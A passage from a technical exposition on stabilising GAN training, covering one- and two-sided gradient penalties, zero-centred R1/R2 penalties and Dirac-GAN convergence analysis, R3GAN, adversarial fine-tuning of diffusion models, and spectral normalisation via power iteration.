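The penalty also acts only at the sampled points. With a batch of 64, each step penalises the critic's gradient at 64 blended images, in a space that has 3,072 dimensions for CIFAR-10. The penalty does not directly constrain the critic's slope away from the lines that join real and generated samples, and it affects the area around each sampled point only through the network's smoothness.

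A sampled penalty only weakly constrains the critic close to any single training image, which matters for memorisation. For example, if the critic has a narrow peak of radius 1 around one training image and generated images lie about 30 units away, a blend lands inside the peak only when $\epsilon$ is above about 0.97, which happens in one draw out of 30. In a dataset of 50,000 images with batches of 64, each image comes up about once in 780 critic steps. The penalty would therefore test that peak directly about once in 23,000 critic steps, or 4,700 generator updates. These figures are only illustrative, and blends of other images could also pass nearby.

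*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality needs a Lipschitz bound over the whole space. The gradient penalty cannot strictly enforce this bound because it is a soft penalty applied at random points. Applied work sometimes overlooks this limitation. For example, *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026), an economics paper, introduces the penalty as a way to enforce the constraint strictly.

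### Random pairs

The derivation gives a slope of 1 on lines between points matched by the optimal transport plan. That plan is unknown during training, so the algorithm pairs real and generated samples at random. In *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov object that the slope need not be 1 on the resulting lines.

A small example shows how large the difference can be. Put real points at $(0,1)$ and $(10,0)$ and generated points at $(0,0)$ and $(10,1)$. The cheapest plan moves each generated point one unit vertically, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. One optimal critic is

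$$f(u,v)=\tfrac12+\big(v-\tfrac12\big)\cos(\pi u/10),$$

which scores both real points 1 and both generated points 0, and whose slope never exceeds 1 in the rectangle between them. Half of all random pairs join points at opposite ends of the rectangle. Midway along such a line this critic is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.16. Averaged over random pairs, its penalty at $\lambda=10$ comes to about 1, which cancels its entire gap.

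Other optimal critics have a slope of 1 almost everywhere and so incur no penalty, but they rise and fall steeply across the empty middle. One of them reaches a score of about 5 there, five times its score for real data. A generated sample there would follow a slope unrelated to where the real data are.

Petzka and colleagues raise a second objection, that the optimal critic may not be differentiable everywhere. If real data sit at 0 and generated data at $-1$ and $1$, the optimal critic is $1-|x|$, which has a corner exactly at the real data. Such corners also occur in higher dimensions when the optimal transport plan splits the mass of one point and sends it in different directions. A smooth network can only approximate the corner by rounding it off, so its slope passes through 0 at the top. The penalty pushes the gradient norm towards 1 there, although the best smooth approximation needs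 it to be small.

### Penalising only slopes above 1

The Lipschitz condition is an inequality, and a slope below 1 does not violate it. Nothing has to push the slope up either, because maximising the gap already makes the critic use its full slope somewhere. Petzka and colleagues therefore proposed a one-sided penalty, which they called WGAN-LP, for Lipschitz penalty:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat x}\big[\max(0,\|\nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x)\|-1)^2\big].$$

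The two penalties differ only where the slope $g$ is below 1, and the difference there is $(1-g)^2$, which is at most 1. The lowest losses under the two penalties therefore differ by at most $\lambda$, so the choice hardly matters when $\lambda$ is small but may matter a great deal when it is large.

Their toy experiments fit this. On three two-dimensional datasets, the two-sided penalty at the recommended $\lambda=10$ did not produce a good critic or generator, but lowering $\lambda$ to 1 stabilised training. With the one-sided penalty, the critic was good within a few iterations at $\lambda=10$, and the results were almost the same at $\lambda=100$. Over 20 runs at $\lambda=5$, the critic's loss oscillated heavily around zero with the two-sided penalty and fell smoothly to zero with the one-sided penalty.

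The difference on CIFAR-10 was smaller. These are the best Inception Scores reached during training:

| $\lambda$ | Two-sided (WGAN-GP) | One-sided (WGAN-LP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

The one-sided penalty scores higher in every row, but its score also falls at large $\lambda$. From its best value to $\lambda=200$ it drops by 0.30, compared with 0.37 for the two-sided penalty. The published spreads, mostly around 0.1, measure variation between sets of generated images, not between training runs, so the smaller gaps could be chance. With class labels and $\lambda=10$, the two-sided penalty scored slightly higher, 8.54 to 8.46. Petzka and colleagues also tracked the two-sided penalty during training and found that at $\lambda=5$ the part due to slopes below 1 almost vanished, so WGAN-GP behaved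 much like WGAN-LP in the setting where it worked well.

Gulrajani and colleagues compared the two-sided and one-sided penalties on 174 random architectures. The two-sided penalty scored higher in 100 trials and the one-sided in 77. (These counts add up to 177, not 174.) They noted that the difference was not statistically significant and thought the one-sided version would probably do better in some settings.

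### What a penalised critic computes

Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, proved that the best value of the critic's objective under the one-sided penalty is the cost of a congested transport problem rather than the Wasserstein distance $W$. In this problem, moving mass through a place costs more when more mass passes through it, like traffic in a city. The cost of congestion is lower where the algorithm samples many blended points. The total cost is strictly larger than $W$ for every $\lambda$, by at least a term proportional to $W^2/\lambda$. The two parallel lines show the same pattern, since substituting the slope $1+\theta/(2\lambda)$ gives a penalised objective of $\theta+\theta^2/(4\lambda)$.

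Their theorem assumes bounded densities and a critic that can be almost any function, so it doesn't account for the limits of real networks. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, tested real networks on problems with known answers. They first chose a 1-Lipschitz function, then moved each sample along the lines on which that function changes at exactly 1 per unit. This makes the chosen function the best critic, so the true distance and the ideal generator gradient can be calculated from it. In high dimensions, including image spaces, none of the methods they tested computed the distance faithfully, not even the two gradient penalties. Many did give a meaningful approximation of the gradient, which is all the generator uses.

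So the success of WGAN-GP can't rest on an accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance. *Gradient penalty from a maximum margin perspective* (2019) adds that the one-centred penalty also improves GANs whose loss is unrelated to that distance. Milne and Nachman speculate that the congestion may help. At each point, the ideal Wasserstein critic's gradient gives only the direction in which mass should move, whereas the penalised critic's gradient also reflects how much mass moves through that point.

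### Searching for the worst pair

Petzka and colleagues tried penalising the Lipschitz ratio itself, $|f(x)-f(y)|/\|x-y\|$, whenever it exceeded 1, using random pairs of real and generated samples. This worked on toy data, but training on CIFAR-10 was very unstable.

Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, suggested that random pairs are the problem, because the ratio between two random points is usually far below the largest ratio nearby. The remedy is to search for a bad pair. WGAN-ALP, for adversarial Lipschitz penalty, does this for every real and generated sample $x$ in the batch:

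1. Start with a random direction $r_0$ of length 1.
2. Move $x$ a distance of 10 in that direction, measure how much the score changes, and differentiate the change with respect to the direction. The normalised result, $r_1$, approximates the direction in which the score changes most.
3. Draw a random length $\varepsilon$ between 0.1 and 10, and compare the scores at $x$ and $x+\varepsilon r_1$.
4. Penalise $\max\!\big(0,\,|f(x)-f(x+\varepsilon r_1)|/\varepsilon-1\big)^2$.

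The search in step 2 is crude. It finds a direction, not a distance, and one iteration only approximates the direction.

On CIFAR-10, with the residual architecture of Gulrajani and colleagues, WGAN-ALP averaged an Inception Score of 8.34 over ten runs and an FID of 12.96. FID compares the features that an image classifier extracts from real and generated images; lower is better. Terjék's table lists WGAN-GP at 7.86 and 18.86, but those figures come from other papers. The WGAN-LP that Terjék trained in the same code is a fairer comparison, and it scored 8.01 and 15.42.

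WGAN-ALP has more settings to tune than the gradient penalties, and it is sensitive to $\lambda$. Training diverged at $\lambda = 0.1$, worked best at 100, and was stable but worse at 10 and 1,000. Even at 100, the critic's gradient norm settled at about 5, five times the target, so the penalty does not strictly enforce the Lipschitz constraint, although it searches for violations.

With batch normalisation in the critic, WGAN-ALP reached an Inception Score of 8.71, while WGAN-GP reached only 6.29 at its best. WGAN-ALP did worse at high resolution. On 1024 by 1024 pixel faces, in a system designed around the gradient penalty, the best FID was 8.69 with the gradient penalty and 14.65 with the adversarial penalty, which also needed an extra term to train at full resolution.

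### The extra cost

Without the penalty, a critic step runs the network forwards and backwards on a real batch and a generated batch, for four passes in total. The gradient penalty adds a forward pass on the blended batch, a backward pass to its pixels, and a backward pass through both of those, which takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes. This brings the total to roughly eight passes for each of the critic's five steps per generator update. The penalty also requires keeping the intermediate results of the backward pass to the pixels in memory.

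The one-sided penalty takes the same amount of computation, since only the final formula changes. Terjék gives about the same running time for WGAN-ALP with a single search step, plus one backpropagation for each further step, and describes spectral normalisation as needing much less computation than any of the penalties.

### The penalty in recent work

*Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (Tavasoli Naeini, Bereyhi and colleagues, 2025) used WGAN-GP as a baseline for a new GAN loss and varied $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10, with training fixed at 20 passes through the data. The FID was 60.8, 59.6, 60.0 and 61.1 for $\lambda$ of 1, 5, 10 and 20. The choice of $\lambda$ made almost no difference over this range, which agrees with the flat part of the table from Petzka and colleagues. The sweep did not reach 100, where the scores in that table began to drop.

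They also held their own loss fixed and changed only the constraint, which separates the penalty's effect from that of the Wasserstein loss. After 30 passes, the FID averaged over three runs was about 380 with no constraint, 96.4 with weight clipping, 51.2 with spectral normalisation and 43.7 with the gradient penalty. Adding spectral normalisation to a weaker gradient penalty gave 44.0, no better than the penalty alone.

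The penalty does not always keep training stable. When the same group trained a WGAN-GP that took class labels as input, with different optimiser settings from their main experiments, the critic's loss diverged to about $-10^6$ and the FID exceeded 300. Under the same penalty, training was normal with their own loss, which is bounded because it passes the critic's score through a sigmoid.

Most applied papers still use the two-sided form, even though the evidence mildly favours the one-sided form. *CANMentor* (2026), a system that detects intrusions in a car's internal network, uses the two-sided form to train a generator of synthetic data. *Bringing Generative Learning to Representation Learning* (2025) also uses it, with five critic updates per step and, in its image experiments, a weight of 1. Its theoretical results assume a critic that satisfies the Lipschitz constraint exactly, which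 the trained critic may not do. *Forecasting Voltage Time Series under Anomalies Using a WGAN Model* (2026) instead builds its forecasting model on WGAN-LP, which uses the one-sided form.

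## Zero-centred gradient penalties and convergence

A critic trained with WGAN-GP can keep a slope of 1 after the generator has matched the data, and that slope moves the generator away again. Zero-centred gradient penalties push the gradient norm towards 0 instead. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, proved that these penalties make training converge if it starts close enough to the solution.

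### When the generator has already matched the data

In the example of the two parallel lines, training should stop at $\theta=0$, where the lines coincide. The gap between the average scores of real and generated points is then 0 for every critic. Any 1-Lipschitz function is therefore an optimal WGAN critic, as Zhou, Liang and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019), so nothing in the objective makes the critic's slope vanish.

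The one-centred penalty makes this worse. At $\lambda=10$ a flat critic has a penalty of 10, while the critics $x$ and $-x$, whose slopes have magnitude 1, have none. The critic therefore slopes up or down, and the generator's next step moves its line off the data. The critic must then reverse its slope to bring the line back. The one-sided penalty is zero for any slope of magnitude up to 1, so it does not flatten the critic either.

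### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder and colleagues studied this behaviour in a GAN with only two parameters, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the point 0. The generator produces a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator is $D(x)=\psi x$, so $\psi$ is its slope. The solution is $\theta=\psi=0$. The general objective is

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z}[f(D(G(z)))]+\mathbb{E}_{p_r}[f(-D(x))],$$

which the discriminator increases and the generator decreases. Here $f$ is the loss applied to a score, not the critic. Generated samples get the higher scores, the reverse of the earlier convention. The original GAN loss corresponds to $f(t)=-\log(1+e^{-t})$, for which $f'(0)=0.5$.

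For the Dirac-GAN, $L=f(\psi\theta)+f(0)$. With very small steps, the two players move at the rates

$$\dot\theta=-\psi f'(\psi\theta),\qquad \dot\psi=\theta f'(\psi\theta).$$

The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of these rates with respect to $\theta$ and $\psi$, describes the motion near the solution. Every term that contains $f''$ also contains a factor of $\theta$ or $\psi$, so it vanishes at the solution and leaves

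$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-f'(0)\\ f'(0)&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues satisfy $\mu^2+f'(0)^2=0$, so $\mu=\pm f'(0)\,i$. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the rate at which the distance from the solution grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. Here the real part is zero, so the players circle near the solution without getting closer to it.

The parameters also circle when they start far from the equilibrium, because the two terms in the rate of change of $\theta^2+\psi^2$, which is $2(\theta\dot\theta+\psi\dot\psi)$, cancel exactly. If the generator starts at $\theta=1$ with a flat discriminator, it reaches the data just as the slope reaches its largest value, 1. The generator then overshoots, the slope reverses, and the cycle repeats.

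Finite step sizes can move the generator and discriminator away from the solution. If both update at the same time with learning rate $h$, each step near the solution multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+h^2f'(0)^2}$. At $h=0.1$ and $f'(0)=0.5$, the distance grows about 3.5-fold in 1,000 steps. If they update alternately, they stay in a stable cycle unless the learning rate is very large.

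This can also happen with images. If real images lie on a thin sheet, a discriminator can slope steeply in directions perpendicular to the sheet without increasing its loss. Even a generator that reproduces the data exactly then receives a gradient that pushes its samples off the sheet. Earlier researchers had proved that unregularised GANs converge locally when the real and generated distributions both fill the whole space. The Dirac-GAN shows that the proof needs this assumption.

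### Adding a zero-centred penalty

The discriminator's gradient is $\psi$ everywhere, so a penalty on its squared norm is $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength. This subtracts $\gamma\psi$ from $\dot\psi$, and the Jacobian at the solution becomes

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&-f'(0)\\ f'(0)&-\gamma\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues now satisfy $\mu(\mu+\gamma)+f'(0)^2=0$, which gives

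$$\mu=-\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-f'(0)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.2$ and $f'(0)=0.5$, the square root is $\sqrt{0.01-0.25}\approx0.49i$, so $\mu\approx-0.1\pm0.49i$. The real part is negative, so the players spiral in towards the solution. Each full turn takes about 12.8 units of time, or $12.8/h$ steps at learning rate $h$, and reduces the distance from the solution to roughly 28% of what it was. Simultaneous updates also converge if $h<0.8$.

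The real part is negative for every positive $\gamma$, but a stronger penalty does not always give faster convergence:

| $\gamma$ | Eigenvalues at $f'(0)=0.5$ | Behaviour near the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\pm0.5i$ | Circles indefinitely |
| 0.2 | $-0.1\pm0.49i$ | Spirals in; the distance halves about every 7 units of time |
| 1 | $-0.5$ (twice) | Moves in without rotating, at the fastest rate |
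| 5 | $-0.05$ and $-4.95$ | Moves in without rotating; the distance halves about every 14 units |

At $\gamma=5$, the penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator receives very little gradient.

### Clipped WGAN and WGAN-GP

The Wasserstein loss is $f(t)=t$, so $f'$ is 1 everywhere. Near the solution, $\psi$ is well inside the clipping interval, so clipping has no effect and the players still rotate. Mescheder and colleagues proved that a clipped WGAN with a fixed learning rate and a fixed number of critic steps per generator step does not generally converge. The best critic's slope also jumps between $-1$ and $1$ when $\theta$ changes sign, and a few small gradient steps cannot move the critic that far.

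WGAN-GP fails to converge for a different reason. Its penalty on the Dirac-GAN is $\lambda(|\psi|-1)^2$, which pushes the discriminator's slope $\psi$ away from 0 most strongly when $\psi$ is close to 0. With $\lambda=10$ and a learning rate of 0.01, $\psi$ changes by about 0.2 at every step near the solution at $\psi=0$, so it cannot settle there.

Suppose the generator starts exactly on the data with $\psi=1$. It moves in the negative direction, and the critic's objective then favours the opposite slope. To reverse its slope, the critic must pass through $\psi=0$, but the penalty holds it near $\psi=1+\theta/20$. With small steps, the generator therefore drifts towards $\theta=-20$. This long drift is partly an artefact of using a critic with one parameter, since a neural network can change direction in other ways.

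These results apply to training with a fixed number of critic steps. Mescheder and colleagues note that keeping the critic exactly optimal, or using a different learning rate for each network, might make both methods converge. They also acknowledge that WGAN-GP works well in practice, which their analysis does not explain.

### R1 and R2

Mescheder and colleagues proposed two zero-centred penalties on the discriminator's raw score. R1 uses real samples and R2 uses generated ones:

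$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_r}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2,\qquad R_2=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2.$$

Both penalties reduce to $\frac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$ in the Dirac-GAN. They simplify an earlier penalty that approximates adding Gaussian noise to the discriminator's inputs. In the Dirac-GAN with the standard loss, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives the same eigenvalues as a penalty with $\gamma=\sigma^2/2$.

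The main theorem covers general GANs, including those whose data lie on a thin sheet. With either penalty, gradient descent converges at an exponential rate if the learning rate is small enough and training starts close enough to a solution. The theorem assumes that:

- the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly;
- the discriminator's score at the solution is 0 on the data and in a small region around them;
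- the discriminator can detect any small departure of the generator from the data;
- the loss satisfies $f'(0)\neq0$ and $f''(0)<0$, as the standard loss does. A separate proof covers the Wasserstein loss.

This result is local and does not specify how close to the equilibrium training must start. A network with random initial weights is unlikely to be close enough. The result also covers only plain gradient descent on exact averages, whereas developers train on small batches, usually with Adam.

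Mescheder and colleagues left the effect of a finite training set to future work. If the training set itself is treated as the data distribution, the solution is a generator that reproduces the training images, so convergence does not protect against memorisation.

In experiments on four two-dimensional datasets with six network designs, R1 and R2 performed about equally well, and slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty. On images, unregularised GANs quickly suffered mode collapse, while training with R1 was stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on face images of 1024 by 1024 pixels.

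### What the penalties bound

R1 does not bound the discriminator's Lipschitz constant at any value of $\gamma$, because it penalises the average squared gradient norm over real images instead of limiting the largest norm over all inputs. If that average is 1, as many as one real image in 100 could have a gradient norm of 10. A discriminator that is flat at every training image but rises steeply just beyond it would have an R1 penalty of zero, however large its Lipschitz constant. R2 has the same limitations on generated images.

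Like the one-centred penalty, R1 and R2 let the discriminator's slope exceed its target during training, as it does in the Dirac-GAN until the generator reaches the data.

In theory, a penalty on the Lipschitz constant itself can combine the zero target with a limit that holds everywhere. Zhou and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the square of the constant and proved that, for a broad class of losses, the game then has a unique equilibrium, at which the generator matches the data and the Lipschitz constant is 0. But this result concerns optimal discriminators and does not show whether gradient descent reaches the equilibrium.

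Zhou and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant using the largest gradient norm among points sampled between real and generated images, and called the resulting penalty MaxGP. It usually performed about as well as the ordinary gradient penalties. With an exponential loss, training diverged under the ordinary penalties, and switching to MaxGP fixed this. On CIFAR-10 with MaxGP, the exponential loss reached an FID of 15.64, compared with 18.35 for the Wasserstein loss.

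### R3GAN

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, used R1 and R2 together to build R3GAN, a GAN without most of the special techniques that developers had accumulated. They combined the penalties with a relativistic loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,x\sim p_r}\big[f\big(D(G(z))-D(x)\big)\big].$$

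The relativistic loss is meant to prevent mode collapse. With the ordinary loss, the discriminator can separate all real samples from all generated ones with a single boundary, and the generator only has to move its samples just past it, so they may all cross at the same place. The relativistic loss compares each generated sample with a real one, which in effect puts a boundary near every real sample, so the generator cannot ignore part of the data. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the relativistic loss has no local minima where the generator omits part of the data, whereas the ordinary loss has exponentially many.

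A loss with no bad minima does not guarantee that gradient descent finds a good one. On the Dirac-GAN the real sample always scores 0, so the relativistic objective is $f(\psi\theta-0)=f(\psi\theta)$, which differs from the ordinary objective only by the constant $f(0)$. The gradients are therefore identical, and the generator and discriminator circle the solution in the same way. Either R1 or R2 restores local convergence, and the proof closely follows that of Mescheder and colleagues. The only notable change is that the discriminator's score at the solution can be any constant on the data, because the loss depends only on differences between scores.

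#### Why R3GAN needs both penalties

In theory one penalty is enough, but the experiments tell a different story. Huang and colleagues trained a small residual network without normalisation on StackedMNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common combinations. They counted how many combinations the generator produced and measured the KL divergence between the generated and true frequencies:

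| Loss and penalties | Combinations produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | Diverged | – |
| Ordinary, R1 only | Diverged | – |

In both runs with only R1, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded. With the relativistic loss, no value of $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 100 prevented this. Early in training the real and generated samples are far apart, so a penalty on real samples does little to limit the gradient on generated samples, which the generator learns from. With both penalties, the average squared gradient norms on real and generated samples were about equal, even early in training.

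StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN for faces, trains stably with R1 alone, without R2, and so did the stripped-down version that Huang and colleagues built. Whether R1 is enough therefore depends on the network and the data.

StyleGAN2 saves computation with lazy regularisation, which computes the penalty only on some batches. When Huang and colleagues applied R1 and R2 this way, once every eight batches, the FID became slightly worse on faces and CIFAR-10, and training failed completely on StackedMNIST and several two-dimensional datasets.

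#### Ablations and FID

Huang and colleagues started from StyleGAN2 and changed it in stages, keeping each network at roughly 25 million parameters or fewer. They trained each version on the same number of 256 by 256 pixel face photographs from the FFHQ dataset.

| Version | FID |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Without its special features | 12.46 |
| With the relativistic loss, R1 and R2 | 11.65 |
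| With modern residual blocks | 9.95 |
| With grouped convolutions and wider blocks | 7.05 |

The new loss improved the FID by only 0.8, and the new architecture improved it by a further 4.6. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made the architectural changes possible. The ablation doesn't test this directly, because it never combines the final architecture with the old loss.

After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN beat several established GANs and diffusion models:

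| Dataset | R3GAN | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 256 by 256 | 2.75 | StyleGAN2: 3.78 |
| FFHQ, 64 by 64 | 1.95 | EDM (diffusion, 79 passes): 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | StyleGAN2 with data augmentation: 2.42 |
| ImageNet, 32 by 32 | 1.27 | DDPM-IP (diffusion, 1,000 passes): 2.87 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 | 2.09 | EDM (diffusion, 79 passes): 2.23 |

StyleGAN-XL, a larger GAN, has a lower FID on four of these five datasets (Huang and colleagues give no figure for the fifth, the smaller FFHQ images). But its discriminator includes a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. FID also relies on an ImageNet classifier, so this can lower the score without making the images look better to people.

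R3GAN's penalty weight $\gamma$ still needs tuning. It starts at ten times its final value, because a stronger penalty helps while the real and generated distributions are far apart. The final value is 0.005 for CIFAR-10 and 15 for the larger face images. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on higher-resolution ImageNet images or on text-to-image generation.

### Training a transformer from scratch

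The same recipe failed when Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, applied it to a standard transformer on 256 by 256 pixel ImageNet images. They used the relativistic loss with both R1 and R2, but approximated the penalties to avoid differentiating through a gradient. For each image $x$, they added a small amount of Gaussian noise $n$ and measured the change in score:

$$\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\approx\mathbb{E}_{n}\left[\frac{\big(D(x)-D(x+\epsilon n)\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}\right],\qquad \epsilon=0.01.$$

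For small $\epsilon$, the score changes by about $\epsilon\,n\cdot\nabla_x D(x)$, and the average of $(n\cdot\nabla_x D)^2$ over the noise $n$ is the squared gradient norm. Each penalised image needs only one more forward pass. Lin and colleagues found that penalising a quarter of each batch worked as well as penalising all of it.

Training diverged at all three penalty weights tested, with FIDs between 172 and 178 after 20 epochs. Adding a transport loss, which penalises the generator for moving its input noise far, improved the best FID to 53.9. The paper's explanation is that a GAN's objective specifies the distribution of the outputs but not which noise should become which image, so the generator keeps drifting between equally good mappings. When the transport loss was gradually weakened over longer training, the largest standard model reached an FID of 2.38 in a single forward pass.

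The convergence theorem only covers training that starts near the solution, so the divergence does not contradict it. Training can still diverge with both penalties and a relativistic loss.

### Fine-tuning diffusion models

Developers also use these penalties to turn a diffusion model into one that needs only a few passes per image. They fine-tune the pretrained model against a discriminator, often alongside other losses. The discriminator is usually a large, frozen pretrained network with small trainable heads that score its features.

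*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) fine-tunes the text-to-image models SDXL and SD3.5-M to generate images in one step, using only an adversarial loss. Its discriminator gives many scores per image, one for each patch at each of several depths. Developers commonly average the scores and apply R1 to the average, which can hide steep slopes. If one score has a slope of 5 in some direction and another has a slope of −5, the average has a slope of zero and so the penalty is zero. *ROAD* instead penalises the average of the squared gradient norms, which is 25 in this example. Computing every score's gradient separately would take too much computation, so the method multiplies each score by a random sign, adds the results and backpropagates once. The squared norm of that gradient, divided by the number of scores, equals the desired penalty on average.

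They compared four versions of R1 on SDXL, with everything else the same. Each figure is the best FID reached during training:

| Penalty | FID |
|---|---|
| R1 on every score (Jacobian R1) | 11.03 |
| R1 on the averaged score | 12.08 |
| R1 on the frozen network's features | 13.65 |
| R1 approximated with random noise | 14.49 |

The original SDXL scored 19.29 in the same evaluation. Approximating R1 with random noise, as Lin and colleagues did, gave the worst result here.

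R1, which penalises the discriminator's slope at real images, did not stabilise ROAD by itself. With an ordinary transformer head, training collapsed despite the R1 penalty on the averaged score. Training succeeded once Li and colleagues also limited the head's Lipschitz constant with spectral normalisation, a bounded form of attention and scaled-down residual branches.

*AgentGarten* (2026) describes a way to compute R1 and R2 exactly at a lower cost. It relies on the frozen weights of the pretrained network, which never need a gradient themselves. The method has three steps:

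1. Backpropagate from the score to the input, which gives the input gradient $g$.
2. Carry $g$ forward through the frozen network to find how its features change when the input moves in the direction of $g$.
3. Compute how fast the head's score changes in that direction of feature space, and differentiate this rate with respect to the head's weights.

The third step involves only the small head, so the method never differentiates through the backward pass of the large network, and it needs no random noise.

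*ImageRAGTurbo* (2026), which describes a one-step text-to-image model, applies spectral normalisation to the convolutional layers of the discriminator's heads instead of using a gradient penalty, because spectral normalisation does not require double backpropagation.

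## Spectral normalisation

Gradient penalties constrain the discriminator's slope only at sampled points. Spectral normalisation, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018, acts on the weights instead, as clipping does. It divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm:

$$\bar W=\frac{W}{\sigma(W)}.$$

The spectral norm of $\bar W$ is 1. If this holds for every layer, the product of the layers' norms is also 1, so the discriminator's raw score is 1-Lipschitz everywhere, even far from the real and generated samples. The usual code enforces a weaker constraint, mostly because of how it treats convolutions.

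### Estimating the norm

The spectral norm of a matrix $W$ is the largest of its singular values, the factors by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. Computing all the singular values at every update would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W$ and then by its transpose $W^{\mathsf T}$, rescaling it to length 1 each time. Every round turns the vector further towards the direction that $W$ stretches most.

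Take

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad v=(1,0).$$

Then $Wv=(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $u=(0.6,0.8)$. Multiplying $u$ by $W^{\mathsf T}$ gives $(5,4)$, whose length, 6.403, is the first estimate of the spectral norm. Rescaling gives $v=(0.781,0.625)$, and a second round gives 6.704. The true value is $\sqrt{45}\approx6.708$.

The other singular value of this matrix is $\sqrt5\approx2.236$, so each round shrinks the unwanted part of $v$ by a factor of $45/5=9$ relative to the wanted part. Convergence is slowest when the two largest singular values are nearly equal, but mistaking one for the other then hardly changes the estimate.

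The published algorithm runs the same calculation from the other side, starting with a stored $u$. Each layer gets a random $u$ before training. At every discriminator update, the algorithm does the following for each layer:

1. Compute $v=W^{\mathsf T}u/\|W^{\mathsf T}u\|$, then replace $u$ with $Wv/\|Wv\|$.
2. Estimate the norm as $\sigma=u^{\mathsf T}Wv$.
3. Run the discriminator with $W/\sigma$ in place of $W$ and backpropagate.
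4. Update $W$ itself, and keep $u$ for the next update.

One round per update is enough because the weights change little between updates, so the stored vector is still nearly right. In the example, the second update would start from the improved vector rather than $(1,0)$.

Spectral normalisation adds little computation. In the layer of Miyato and colleagues' CIFAR-10 discriminator that has 256 filters of size 3 by 3, power iteration uses each weight twice. The forward pass uses each weight at 64 positions in each image, so with a batch of 64 images it needs about 2,000 times as many multiplications. On CIFAR-10, training took 10–20% longer than with weight normalisation, a simpler rescaling. On the larger images of STL-10, it took almost the same time as with no normalisation.

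### Errors in the estimate

Power iteration approaches the spectral norm from below, because $u^{\mathsf T}Wv$ cannot exceed $\sigma(W)$ when $u$ and $v$ have length 1. Dividing by an estimate that is too small leaves the normalised matrix with a norm above 1. In the example, the norm is 1.048 after the first round and 1.0006 after the second. Miyato and colleagues tracked seven convolutional layers during CIFAR-10 training and found values of about 1 to 1.05, though two layers were off by more than 0.1 early on. If eight layers all had a norm of 1.05, the bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant would be 1.48.

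This underestimate of the spectral norm hardly matters for stabilising a GAN, but it does matter for quoting the bound. *Quantum Orthogonal Separable Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) corrects for it by multiplying each layer's bound by the ratio of the true norm to the estimate. *Non-Vacuous Certification of Transport MCMC via Oscillation-Controlled Normalizing Flows* (2026) uses one round of power iteration per training step and ten when it evaluates the final bound, which still gives an underestimate. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, derived a correction that turns the estimate into an upper bound with some probability. Running power iteration from 128 random starting vectors and taking the largest result brings the chance of failure below one in a trillion.

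They also found that the stored vector can get stuck on batch normalisation layers. Batch normalisation multiplies each feature by its own factor, so power iteration converges to the single feature with the largest factor. The vector's other entries become zero, and multiplication keeps them at zero even if another feature's factor later becomes the largest. Adding a little noise to the vector at each step fixes this.

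### Training through the division

Step 3 backpropagates through the division as well, since $\sigma$ depends on $W$. Let $G$ be the gradient of the discriminator's objective with respect to $\bar W$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma(W)}\big(G-\lambda\,uv^{\mathsf T}\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $G$ and $\bar W$. The matrix $uv^{\mathsf T}$ represents the direction that the layer stretches most. When $\lambda$ is positive, the update takes weight away from that direction, which keeps the layer from becoming too sensitive to one feature. The strength of this correction depends on the current batch.

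Luo and colleagues contrast this with an earlier method by Yoshida and Miyato, which adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_l\sigma(W^l)^2$ to the loss, with a fixed coefficient $\lambda$. That penalty pushes the spectral norms down by the same rule regardless of the data and does not hold them at a chosen value.

Scaling $W$ by a positive constant leaves $\bar W$ unchanged, so the gradient with respect to $W$ has no component along $W$. A plain gradient step therefore changes the direction of $W$ and slightly increases its norm. As the norm grows, a step of the same size changes the direction less, which acts like a falling learning rate.

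### Why the other singular values matter

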